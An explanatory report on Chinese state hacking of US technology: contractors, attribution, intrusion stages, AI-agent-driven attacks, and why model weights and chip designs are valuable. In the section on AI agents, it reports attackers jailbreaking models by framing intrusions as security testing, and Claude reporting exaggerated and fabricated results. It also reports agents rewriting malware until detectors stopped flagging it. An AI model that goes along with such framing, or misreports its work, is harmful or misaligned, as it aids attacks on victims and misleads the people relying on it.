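# Chinese state hacking aimed at AI models, chip designs, quantum technology and cloud computing

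## Who are the Chinese state hackers, and how does an intrusion work?

Chinese state hackers break into computer systems as members of the Chinese government's own services or as contractors working for it. In September 2024, hackers at a private company in Nanjing entered the networks of three US Department of Energy national laboratories through a previously unknown flaw in an Ivanti remote-access appliance. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service, had paid the company for hacking, according to an FBI affidavit unsealed in August 2026 and described by the newsletter The Bureau.

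The US security company CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that China-affiliated hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China denies all the accusations. Most of what the public knows comes from American investigators, prosecutors and security firms, and courts have tested very little of it.

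### The ministry, the army and the contractors

The MSS does work that in the United States falls partly to the CIA and partly to the FBI, and stealing technology is one of its several jobs. When the Justice Department charged two men with hacking for the ministry's Shanghai bureau, it listed domestic counterintelligence, non-military foreign intelligence and parts of political security among the ministry's duties. The department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* lists the ministry's aims as repression of critics abroad, economic espionage and foreign intelligence.

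The People's Liberation Army has its own hackers. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five officers of its Unit 61398 with stealing secrets from American nuclear, metals and solar companies. In the Nanjing case, the company's clients included both the army and the MSS, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026). The Bureau reports that some of the hackers were former soldiers who used their old contacts to win contracts.

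More is public about i-Soon than about any other contractor. In February 2024, somebody posted a large batch of its internal files online, including staff chats and sales material. In March 2025, the Justice Department charged eight of its employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon sometimes hacked to order, when an MSS or police office wanted a particular victim. At other times it broke in on its own initiative, then looked for a buyer. It sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries across 31 provinces and municipalities, and it charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox. It also trained police staff to hack without its help.

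i-Soon's alleged targets were mostly dissidents, news organizations, religious groups and Asian foreign ministries, so the case is better evidence for how the market works than for the theft of technology. Two freelancers whom prosecutors charged the same day come closer. Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai allegedly went after US technology companies, defense contractors and universities, among others, for profit, in campaigns that ran from 2013 to 2024. Zhou sold some of what Yin stole through i-Soon. Only some of their customers had connections to the Chinese government or military.

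This makes it hard to say which hacking counts as "state" hacking. A freelancer might steal chip designs in the hope of selling them, and an MSS bureau might buy them a month later, so the state gets the designs without having ordered the theft. Security companies therefore use the label "China-nexus", which means only that they link the activity to China, not that they have proof of a government order.

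The state can also control its hackers much more tightly. Xu Zewei was working for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network when, prosecutors allege, officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau directed him to break into American computers. The charges cover the theft of COVID-19 research and a mass break-in, known as Hafnium, through flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Italian police arrested him in Milan in July 2025, and he first appeared in a Houston court in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*. Greig (2026) reported in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* that his co-defendant Zhang Yu, the director of another Shanghai company, is still free and that the State Department is offering $10 million for information on his whereabouts. Unlike Xu, the i-Soon defendants, Yin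 and Zhou were all at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and nobody can cross-examine the witnesses in a case until a defendant appears in court.

The company in the laboratories case, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, sold tools as well as labor. Its hackers, whom US officials call QTFY, built QScan, a scanner, and QTRouter, a system for disguising traffic. They used both tools themselves and sold access to other operators. The Justice Department (2026) seized the internet domains that both tools depended on.

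### Why one group has several names

Silk Typhoon, Emissary Panda and UNC5221 may all be names for the same hackers. Each security company sees mainly its own customers' networks, groups intrusions that look alike, and names each cluster by its own scheme. Microsoft uses weather terms, with Typhoon for China, Sleet for North Korea, and Storm plus a number for a cluster it has yet to place, such as Storm-0558, which got into US officials' cloud email in 2023. CrowdStrike calls Chinese groups Pandas. Google uses UNC, for "uncategorized", plus a number for a cluster that its analysts have not yet tied to a known group.

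The companies' names for hacking groups do not match one to one. In its March 2025 announcement, the Justice Department listed eight other names for APT27, Yin and Zhou's group, including the three above. SecurityWeek's *Alleged Chinese State Hacker Extradited to US* equates Silk Typhoon with Hafnium and Murky Panda. So one Microsoft name matches two different CrowdStrike names, depending on the source, probably because the companies used different evidence to define the groups. The number of names is therefore a poor guide to the number of hackers, and two reports that name different groups may describe a single campaign.

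### How investigators decide who did it

Attribution is a judgment about who carried out an intrusion, given with a stated level of confidence. Investigators usually start with the malware (the programs an intruder leaves behind), the infrastructure (the servers and internet addresses the intruder used) and the choice of victims.

All of these clues can mislead. Hackers share malware, and both APT27 and another Chinese group, Mustang Panda, installed a program called PlugX on their victims' networks. US officials removed PlugX from thousands of American computers in early 2025 (Kapko 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*). Hackers also share infrastructure. An address inside QTRouter identifies only QTRouter, which any of its paying customers might have been using. The choice of victim is a useful clue when only one government would plausibly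 want the data, but it is less useful when contractors scan everything. Organizations that complained about attacks from QTFY's rented servers included an Ohio medical center and a Missouri insurance agency.

The Nanjing case is stronger than most because it rests on records that only a police force can get. The Bureau retells the investigation from the affidavit. In August 2019 somebody twice tried to exploit a known flaw in a device protecting a NASA server, but NASA had already installed the patch and both attempts failed. The attacking address belonged to an account in the name of a man in Changsha, who had given two Gmail addresses. Search warrants to Google turned up five connected accounts, and shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies showed that the same user was behind some of them. The FBI later traced a payment of $85.70 for a domain built into QTFY's tools. Somebody had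 made it through PayPal with an Agricultural Bank of China card, from an internet address in Jiangsu, the province around Nanjing.

That took seven years. A security company works from malware and server addresses, without search warrants, so its attributions deserve less confidence. Even bank records identify the person who paid for a domain much better than the official who wanted the laboratories hacked.

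AI is also making skill a less reliable clue to who is behind an attack. Analysts used to take a polished, many-sided operation as a sign of a state with money and staff. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that this no longer works. It said a hacktivist, some profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns against many victims that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

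### The stages of an intrusion

Many of the documented break-ins began at internet-facing equipment, such as the gateways staff use to log in from home. QScan searched for such equipment constantly. Its results went into a database that now holds nearly a decade of scans, Uren writes, so when a new flaw was published the hackers could look up who owned the affected product. The scanner carried more than 200 exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw), and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks, according to Kapko. In May 2024, QTFY stole configuration files and user-account details from more than 300 US organizations by exploiting a flaw in a gateway made by the security company Check Point, only days after the flaw was disclosed.

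Defenders can keep hackers out by patching a flaw before it is exploited, as NASA did in 2019. They can't do this when the hackers learn of the flaw before the manufacturer does, as happened to the laboratories, because no patch exists yet. Intruders can also come in through a supplier. If they control a software or cloud company, they may be able to reach the organizations that depend on it without attacking them directly.

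Next the intruder needs persistence, a way back in that survives a restart or a patch for the original flaw. APT27 used PlugX for this. Stolen passwords can also work, and they leave less evidence for defenders to find.

The device at the edge of a network seldom holds anything worth stealing, so the intruder has to map the network, collect the passwords and login tokens of people with wider access, and go from machine to machine until they reach a mailbox, a file server or a code store. This is probably most of the work for a thief who wants chip design files or the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that hold its abilities). It is probably also the defenders' best chance to catch the thief, because an engineer's account looks strange when it suddenly opens systems it has never touched.

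The intruders then collect data and send it out of the network, a step called exfiltration. Prosecutors allege that APT27's members identified the data they wanted and copied it to servers under their control. Outsiders often cannot confirm that data was taken, because logs go missing, intruders encrypt what they send, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. A report that hackers "breached" a company therefore does not necessarily mean they stole anything.

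The hackers also have to hide where the traffic goes, since even a careless defender might notice a large transfer to Nanjing. They usually do this with a botnet, a network of home routers, cameras and other devices hijacked without their owners' knowledge. QTRouter passed connections through such devices, along with rented servers and commercial proxy services, so that an operation run from China seemed to come from a device near its victim. Such networks can last for years. The KV botnet, which the hackers of Volt Typhoon used, had run for nearly two years when the US government disrupted it in December 2023. Another, Raptor Train, formed in May 2020 and lasted until September 2024, by which time it had more than 200,000 devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. US officials also traced Raptor Train to a Chinese technology company.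 Uren argues that the botnets are too useful for Beijing to give up, and notes that a sister network of KV has more than doubled in size since the 2023 disruption.

### Which stages AI agents now perform

In November 2025 Anthropic published the first detailed account of a state group using an AI for most of this work. It reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. The operators told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from scanning and finding flaws to harvesting passwords and sorting stolen data, while people picked the targets and approved a few key steps. Anthropic also said that some of the results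 Claude reported were exaggerated and others were fabricated.

Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had released no technical traces, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, that others could use to check its account. Some also doubted that the AI had acted as autonomously as the company said. The first objection is fair, especially for the attribution to China, for which the public has only Anthropic's word. The claim that AI agents can carry out most stages of an intrusion is much better supported, because many others have since reported the same thing.

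By September 2026, Anthropic was finding that way of working among every class of attacker it investigated. Its most detailed example of a state operation involves a Russian group. The group's agents watched for security products that flagged its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until none detected it, in effect automating persistence. The agents also extracted and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

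*Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion piece, describes what the Israeli firm Dream called the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days in July 2026, up to eight agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not say who was responsible. The piece also cites a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware.

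Artex is the tool that has drawn the most attention since. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026. It was meant for defense, and he took it down in October after attackers had adopted it, but copies and modified versions still circulate. Artex has no AI model of its own. An operator connects one and types a goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn the goal into commands and run them. On 13 November the FBI warned that Artex automates intrusions from reconnaissance through exfiltration, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Attackers mostly plug in Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash family, which did not visibly refuse when the attackers framed the job as security testing.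 The FBI listed semiconductors and technology among the industries attacked. Amazon found China-linked groups using Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then using the stolen access to hunt for more keys.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX, the agentic AI framework* (2026) names two Chinese groups, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, among the framework's users. They use ARTEX to speed up network reconnaissance, password attacks and the exploitation of web applications. So far, the Chinese groups that Microsoft watches seem to have automated the early, easily detected stages of an intrusion, adding to their existing methods.

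Artex typically bombards its targets with exploits for known flaws, which makes it noisy. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), Joe Lin, whose company Twenty builds offensive hacking tools for the US side, said that users give up stealth and depth for speed. That suits hackers who want many quick break-ins, but it seems less suited to those who need to stay undetected in a chip designer's network for months. However, the Russian group's self-repairing malware suggests that agents can learn stealth too.

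The most serious accusation came in early December 2026, when The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex in November to get into an intelligence system that serves the CIA, an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department's payment systems. No AI or chip company was among the named victims. The attribution comes from anonymous officials, and no US agency has made it publicly, as YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) points out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has confirmed an intrusion into an unclassified system, and the Agriculture Department has confirmed a "cyber threat", but the FBI has not commented publicly on its database.

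The officials cited the use of Artex, other forensic details they did not describe, and the choice of targets. Artex is very weak evidence on its own, because Microsoft has also seen two North Korean groups and two criminal gangs use it. The security company SpyCloud added that activity on a server the hackers seemed to be renting matched the Chinese working day, but Singapore, Manila and Perth keep the same hours. The officials may well be right, and they have grown more confident since November, but most of the evidence that convinced them is unpublished. They did not say whether the hackers work for the MSS, the army or a contractor.

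### China's denial and its counter-accusations

The Chinese government routinely rejects such charges. Liu Chang, the spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, objected to "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China" in a reply to the Times, according to YAC News. He added that Beijing wants countries to agree on common rules for AI and online security.

In August 2026 an error in the Justice Department's first announcement about QTFY gave China something more specific to point to. The announcement listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and several departments as "victims" of QTFY's intrusions. The department revised the text after China objected to the charge of state sponsorship, according to *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over 'state-sponsored' charges* (The News International, 2026). *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two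 days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the new version called the agencies targets and made clear that the hackers had breached only some of them. The Senate and the Federal Reserve were among those that had kept the hackers out. The mistake was embarrassing after a seven-year investigation, and it is a good reason to ask who on any official list was merely scanned and who lost data. The correction did not change the core of the case, including the September 2024 intrusions at the Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

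China also accuses the United States of the same conduct. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as agents of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and blamed them for attacks on the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October, the MSS accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The general charge is plausible, since documents leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Beijing can fairly complain about double standards, but American hacking of China is not evidence of whether QTFY hacked the laboratories.

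## Which US technologies do they target?

Almost every public source on what Chinese state hackers want mentions AI and chips. American warnings and Chinese plans also mention quantum technology, but counts of actual break-ins hardly ever do. US officials seldom list cloud computing among the technologies China wants to steal, but government-backed intruders are found in cloud systems more and more often.

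The hackers' orders are mostly secret, so the evidence about their targets is indirect. US officials list technologies whose loss would hurt the United States, whether or not anyone has tried to steal them. Chinese planners list technologies they want the country to have, however it obtains them. Security companies count the intrusions they detect, but often cannot tell what the hackers were looking for.

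### What US officials list

In October 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US office that coordinates work against foreign spies, chose five fields to focus on in its warnings to industry: AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, the bioeconomy and autonomous systems such as drones. Cloud computing was not included. The center chose the fields where it thought the stakes for the US economy and national security were greatest, so the list reflects possible losses rather than observed attacks. It also covers every way a technology can leave the country, including investment, hiring and research partnerships.

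The newest full assessment is the *Annual Threat Assessment* that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March. It is the first edition with a separate section on technology, according to Kozlowskyj (2026) in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and judge that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They treat advanced chips as the foundation of AI research. They also warn that a powerful enough quantum computer, which no country has yet built, could break the encryption that now protects financial, medical and government data.

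A few pages later, the agencies call China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American government, company and infrastructure networks. They do not connect the two judgments. They do not accuse China of hacking AI companies, chip designers or quantum laboratories in either the technology section or the cyber section. Neither section mentions the cloud, though the cyber section refers to attacks on "core global IT resources", which could include it. Kozlowskyj noted that the assessment also leaves out Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two of the best-known Chinese hacking groups, so an omission from it is poor evidence that nothing happened.

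US intelligence issued a blunter warning in the autumn that China was mobilizing its government, private firms and ordinary citizens to steal advanced AI and chip technology through hacking and seduction by spies, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting American AI companies.

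Unusually, David Feith named all four technologies in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He listed frontier AI labs, quantum companies, chip factories and cloud platforms among the private businesses that now hold strategically important technology, and said that Chinese intelligence "has every reason" to follow American innovation into them. He seems right about the motive, but a motive isn't evidence of actual hacking, and he made the argument while calling for more counterintelligence work.

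The FBI has said more about how much China tries to steal than about which technologies it targets. In early 2022 Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, said that over 2,000 of its investigations focused on Chinese government attempts to steal information or technology, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *FBI Chief*. That total does not separate hacking from theft by employees, or chips from other technologies. In September 2026 Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's cyber division, said that hackers working for Beijing pose a "significant risk", according to Combs (2026), *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals*.

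The current FBI director gave a more specific example in May 2026, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the FBI had won its first conviction for AI-related economic espionage that January (Patel, 2026, *Statement of Kash Patel*). The defendant was a Google engineer, not a hacker. Likewise, when the FBI and two other US agencies warned in September that China was extracting abilities from frontier models, they were referring not to hacking but to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

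### What China's industrial plans show

China's government publishes its technological ambitions in some detail. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, set out ten priority sectors. The first was new information technology, which included chips, and the others ranged from aircraft and ships to farm machinery and medical devices. AI, quantum technology and cloud computing had no sector of their own. According to an encyclopedia article, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the 2015 plan's target for self-sufficiency in chips was 70 percent, and China missed it by roughly 50 percentage points.

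China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which its legislature passed in March 2026, runs until 2030. All four technologies appear in it, according to the English translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The most urgent language is about chips. The planners promise "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. They want better advanced manufacturing processes, high-performance processors and high-density memory, along with the equipment and materials for making them.

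MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) used a similar phrase, "extraordinary measures", for AI and quantum technology, but the translated plan covers those two in a separate passage about frontier research. The passage on chips is partly about "weak links" in China's supply chains, where the country is trying to catch up and where stolen designs would presumably help most. The planners sound more confident about AI and quantum technology.

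The planners' AI goals include high-performance AI chips, the software to run them, better model architectures and "pathways towards general AI". For quantum technology, they want a communication network that links satellites with ground stations, more precise measuring devices and a fault-tolerant universal quantum computer, meaning a general-purpose machine that works correctly despite errors in its parts. Their goals for cloud computing are more modest. They want Chinese-made cloud software and more public cloud services, which they treat as infrastructure to build, like fiber-optic networks.

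The plan's 20 headline indicators include a target for the digital economy but none for chip self-sufficiency. The digital economy's core industries should grow from 10.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. According to the encyclopedia article, Beijing now cares less about how many chips it makes than about how far computing spreads through the economy. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of unconventional measures. Beijing may instead have left out a chip target because it had just missed the previous one by 50 points.

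These plans cover almost everything, so a match between a plan and a hacked company is weak evidence of who broke in or why. The 15th also calls for cruise ships, ball screws, gene therapies, humanoid robots, a deep-sea station and farm machinery for hilly land. An analyst who starts with a hacked company and looks for a matching line will nearly always find one. Security companies and officials still often point to the plans to explain why hackers chose a particular victim.

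The plans also do not reveal how China intends to get the technology. The methods they describe are research funding, tax breaks, training and international cooperation, and the 15th promises stronger protection of intellectual property. Wanting to lead in a technology is not evidence of theft either. The US threat assessment notes that the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain are investing billions in quantum computing too. The terms hackers search for inside a network are a better clue to their targets, and one group's keyword list is public, that of the group Google calls UNC6508.

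### What CrowdStrike counted

A CrowdStrike report published on 9 June 2026 found that China-affiliated hackers were the biggest espionage threat to technology companies. It covers intrusions from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. According to Insurance Journal, CrowdStrike defined the sector as companies that research, develop or distribute computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors or software. CrowdStrike did not identify any victims.

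Groups linked to China accounted for 58.5 percent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against these companies, according to TechInformed. Groups linked to North Korea accounted for 22 percent, Iran 14.6 percent and Russia 4.9 percent.

CrowdStrike named five Chinese groups that targeted technology more than any other industry: Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda. CrowdStrike's (2026) blog summary of the report describes what three of them did. Warp Panda repeatedly targeted North American technology organizations, broke in through software flaws and kept its access.

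Sunrise Panda's victims were non-American technology companies in East and Southeast Asia. It was especially interested in their mail systems, which CrowdStrike thinks may offer a route to government messages. This counts as an attack on the technology sector, although it is also traditional political spying.

Murky Panda ran a password-spraying campaign against more than 340 organizations, trying a few common passwords on many accounts because repeated guesses on one account would lock it. The blog post describes the victims as "primarily U.S.-based" and spread across sectors, with technology among the most affected. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) omitted "primarily" and said that the campaign had "impacted" more than 340 US-based entities. Neither document gives the number of organizations where a password worked, so they don't show how many organizations, or how many technology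 companies, Murky Panda breached.

CrowdStrike also found that the Chinese groups wanted to use breached suppliers to reach their customers. An IT services firm may therefore be a target because of its clients, even if it has invented nothing that China wants.

### How far the headline figure holds up

The 58.5 percent figure excludes Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike says they do this mainly to raise money for the regime. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike excluded the group because its many operations would have skewed the data. Neither the press release nor the blog post mentions the exclusion next to the headline figure.

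Famous Chollima carried out 47 percent of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions against the sector, in which a person types commands inside the victim's system instead of relying on automated malware. If China accounted for 58.5 percent of the remaining intrusions, its share of the total would fall to about 31 percent. North Korea's would rise to about 59 percent, almost exactly China's share in the headline.

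This is only an illustration, because the 58.5 percent is a share of targeted intrusions, which may include some that relied on malware, while the 47 percent is a share of hands-on operations. There is also a good case for the exclusion, because a fake employee who is mostly after a salary is a different problem from a hacker who wants chip designs, and adding the two together would tell us little about espionage. But a reader who sees only "58 percent" will probably assume, wrongly, that it covers all state hacking of technology companies.

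The 31 percent figure also excludes criminals. Financially motivated attackers carried out 65 percent of the hands-on operations against the sector. If states were behind all the rest, and the 31 percent is roughly right, Chinese groups would account for about 11 percent of the total. A technology company that discovers an intruder is much more likely to have found a criminal seeking a ransom than the MSS, though the MSS may be harder to detect.

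The percentages may also be based on a small number of intrusions. CrowdStrike's public summaries do not give the total, but the smallest that produces all four shares is 41, with 24 intrusions for China, nine for North Korea, six for Iran and two for Russia. Larger totals are also possible. If the real total is close to 41, a single newly discovered intrusion would change China's share by a percentage point or more.

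CrowdStrike reported that technology companies suffered 20 percent of all the hands-on intrusions it observed in the first quarter of 2026, more than any other sector. North American organizations suffered 45 percent of the hands-on intrusions against the technology sector. Like other security companies, CrowdStrike sees mainly its own customers' networks, so both figures might partly reflect who buys its products. It also sells protection against the threats it describes, which gives it a reason to make them sound alarming. CrowdStrike still has much better data than most outsiders, but its counts do not measure Chinese hacking as a whole.

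The 58.5 percent figure covers a broad sector, which is the most serious limit on using it to identify the technologies China wants. A chip designer, a consulting firm and a regional email host all count equally. The public summaries do not break the intrusions down into AI, chips, quantum technology and cloud computing, so the figure does not measure intrusions in any one of them.

### "Steals" or "likely"?

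CrowdStrike makes a stronger claim about AI in its press release than in its blog post. The press release is headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build" and quotes Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on hacking groups, as saying that "AI capabilities are the prize adversaries are after". In the blog post, CrowdStrike writes that the Chinese operations "appear to be driven by" an interest in technology, intellectual property and other information that the Communist Party wants, and that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target".

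CrowdStrike says "likely" because it infers from China's goal of technological self-sufficiency that the country's hackers probably want AI. It does not cite an intrusion in which a Chinese group took a model, training code or anything else specific to AI. The inference is reasonable, and it would be surprising if Chinese intelligence had no interest in frontier models. But showing that China wants AI and that its hackers break into technology companies does not establish that they steal AI.

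The Chinese Embassy in Washington dismissed the report, as it has other such accusations, according to Insurance Journal.

### Comparing the sources

Summaries of the June report give no separate figure for cloud computing, but CrowdStrike's yearly *Global Threat Report* (2026) covers "cloud-conscious" intrusions, in which the intruder knowingly exploits features particular to cloud systems. It reported that these rose by 37 percent in 2025, and by 266 percent among state-backed groups. The 266 percent figure covers all countries, not just China, and may partly reflect a small starting number.

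| Source | AI | Chips | Quantum | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counterintelligence list, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | Yes, as a field of rivalry | Yes, as the basis of AI | Yes, as a field of rivalry | Not in its technology or cyber sections |
| FBI director's testimony, May 2026 | One conviction, of an employee | No | No | No |
| *Made in China 2025* | No sector of its own | Yes | No sector of its own | No sector of its own |
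| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Yes | Yes, with the most urgent wording | Yes | Yes, as infrastructure and software |
| CrowdStrike's 2026 reports | "Likely" a target, no separate count | Part of the sector, no separate count | Not in the sector definition | State-backed intrusions up 266%, all countries |

Cloud computing is probably missing from the American lists because they focus on inventions a rival could copy. A hacker may be far more interested in the customers whose data a cloud provider holds than in how the provider's software works.

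The sources' agreement on AI is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. The 2030 date in the US threat assessment matches a goal that Beijing published in its 2017 plan for AI, and CrowdStrike reasoned from China's stated ambitions when it judged that AI was a likely target. Some of what American officials and security companies say about China's targets comes from Chinese plans rather than from thefts they observed.

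## Why are AI models and chip designs worth stealing?

Anyone who copies the weights of a frontier AI model can run it without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to train. A stolen chip design is worth less to most thieves, because they still need a factory that can make the chip. American export controls give China more reason to steal both, but they also make some of what it steals harder to use.

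### What a thief could take from an AI company

A model's weights are the most obvious thing to steal, because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. According to RAND (2024), an American research organization, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, to run the model. RAND estimated that the computing power costs under half a cent for every 750 words or so, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then retrain the model to drop its safeguards, and the company that built it can't see what the stolen copy is used for.

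Training methods may be worth more than model weights in the long run, because a thief can use a stolen method to improve every model they train afterward, whereas a weight file gives them only one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), makes this argument using the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. Someone who stole this technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made all their later models much more useful.

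The report also cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

Some methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others can be explained in a few sentences. An employee could reveal one of these in conversation at a party, and a hacker might find one in a slide deck or a chat message without accessing the servers that hold the weights.

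Training data is usually less exclusive because AI companies scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from brokers. The exception is probably data a company makes for itself, such as worked solutions by paid experts or practice tasks for AI agents.

Evaluation results and research plans are small files that a thief can use just by reading them. Evaluations show what an unreleased model can do, including how well it can hack, and where its safeguards fail. Research plans and experiment logs show which ideas worked and which failed. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Epoch argues that a competitor who learned what works could reproduce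 the results for a fraction of the original cost.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and its developer stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second carries a billion bits each second, so copying the file takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

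Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the time. A thief who limited the transfer to one megabit per second, hoping to go unnoticed, would need about 93 days. Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes, so the example is more likely too small than too large. It also assumes that nobody interrupts the transfer, and RAND thinks the size of the files makes theft easier to detect or prevent.

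The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, which Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. If the run cost $500 million, a thief who copied the model in 2.2 hours would take about $60,000 worth of training every second.

That comparison understates what the developer spent. Epoch's estimates count only the wear on the chips and the energy used in each run. They leave out earlier experiments and pay for research staff, which an earlier Epoch AI study put at 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although a good part of that presumably went on serving customers.

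### What a thief could take from a chip designer

Most designers of advanced chips, including Nvidia, own no factories and send their designs to a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. Several companies therefore hold the valuable files, and a hacker can target the one with the weakest defenses.

A chip design starts as a logic description, code that specifies what the chip does at each tick of its clock. Engineers can read, learn from and change this code. They can also adapt it for a different factory, though this takes a lot of work and the resulting chip may be slower or use more power. An intelligence service might search the code for flaws to exploit in finished chips.

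Design software then helps engineers turn the logic into a physical layout, drawings that fix the position of every transistor and wire. The manufacturer uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which it prints the chip's patterns onto silicon. The layout is the design file closest to a finished product, but also the least flexible, because engineers draw it for one factory's process.

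To draw a chip's layout, designers need the process design kit of the factory that will make it. This confidential package describes the factory's transistors and how closely they can be placed, and includes models for simulating them. A thief with the kit could design chips for that process, and a rival manufacturer could learn how good the process is. But the kit doesn't contain the machine settings, materials and cleaning steps that a competitor would need to make the same transistors.

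Chip design software is worth stealing too, because nobody can design a modern chip by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply most of it. An unlicensed copy may work well for a while, but its users get no support, and they need updates whenever a manufacturer introduces a new process.

### How export controls raise the value of theft

Theft is more attractive when the legal alternatives are slow, expensive or unavailable. The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has mostly tightened the rules since. It relaxed one rule in January 2026, when it began considering applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under strict conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In May the department reminded sellers that the license requirement also covers Chinese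 companies' operations outside China, according to Quartz (2026).

Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, for example by training a model in a Malaysian data center. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it said would stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power.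 An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centers that operate together count as one. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days to get a license if they want to keep their Chinese customers without risking further restrictions.

The US government has been less consistent about design software. In August 2022 it restricted exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. In May 2025 it told the three main suppliers to stop selling to China without a license, then lifted the order in early July. A Chinese chip designer could reasonably conclude that it might lose its tools at a few days' notice, and a stolen copy of the software would give it some protection.

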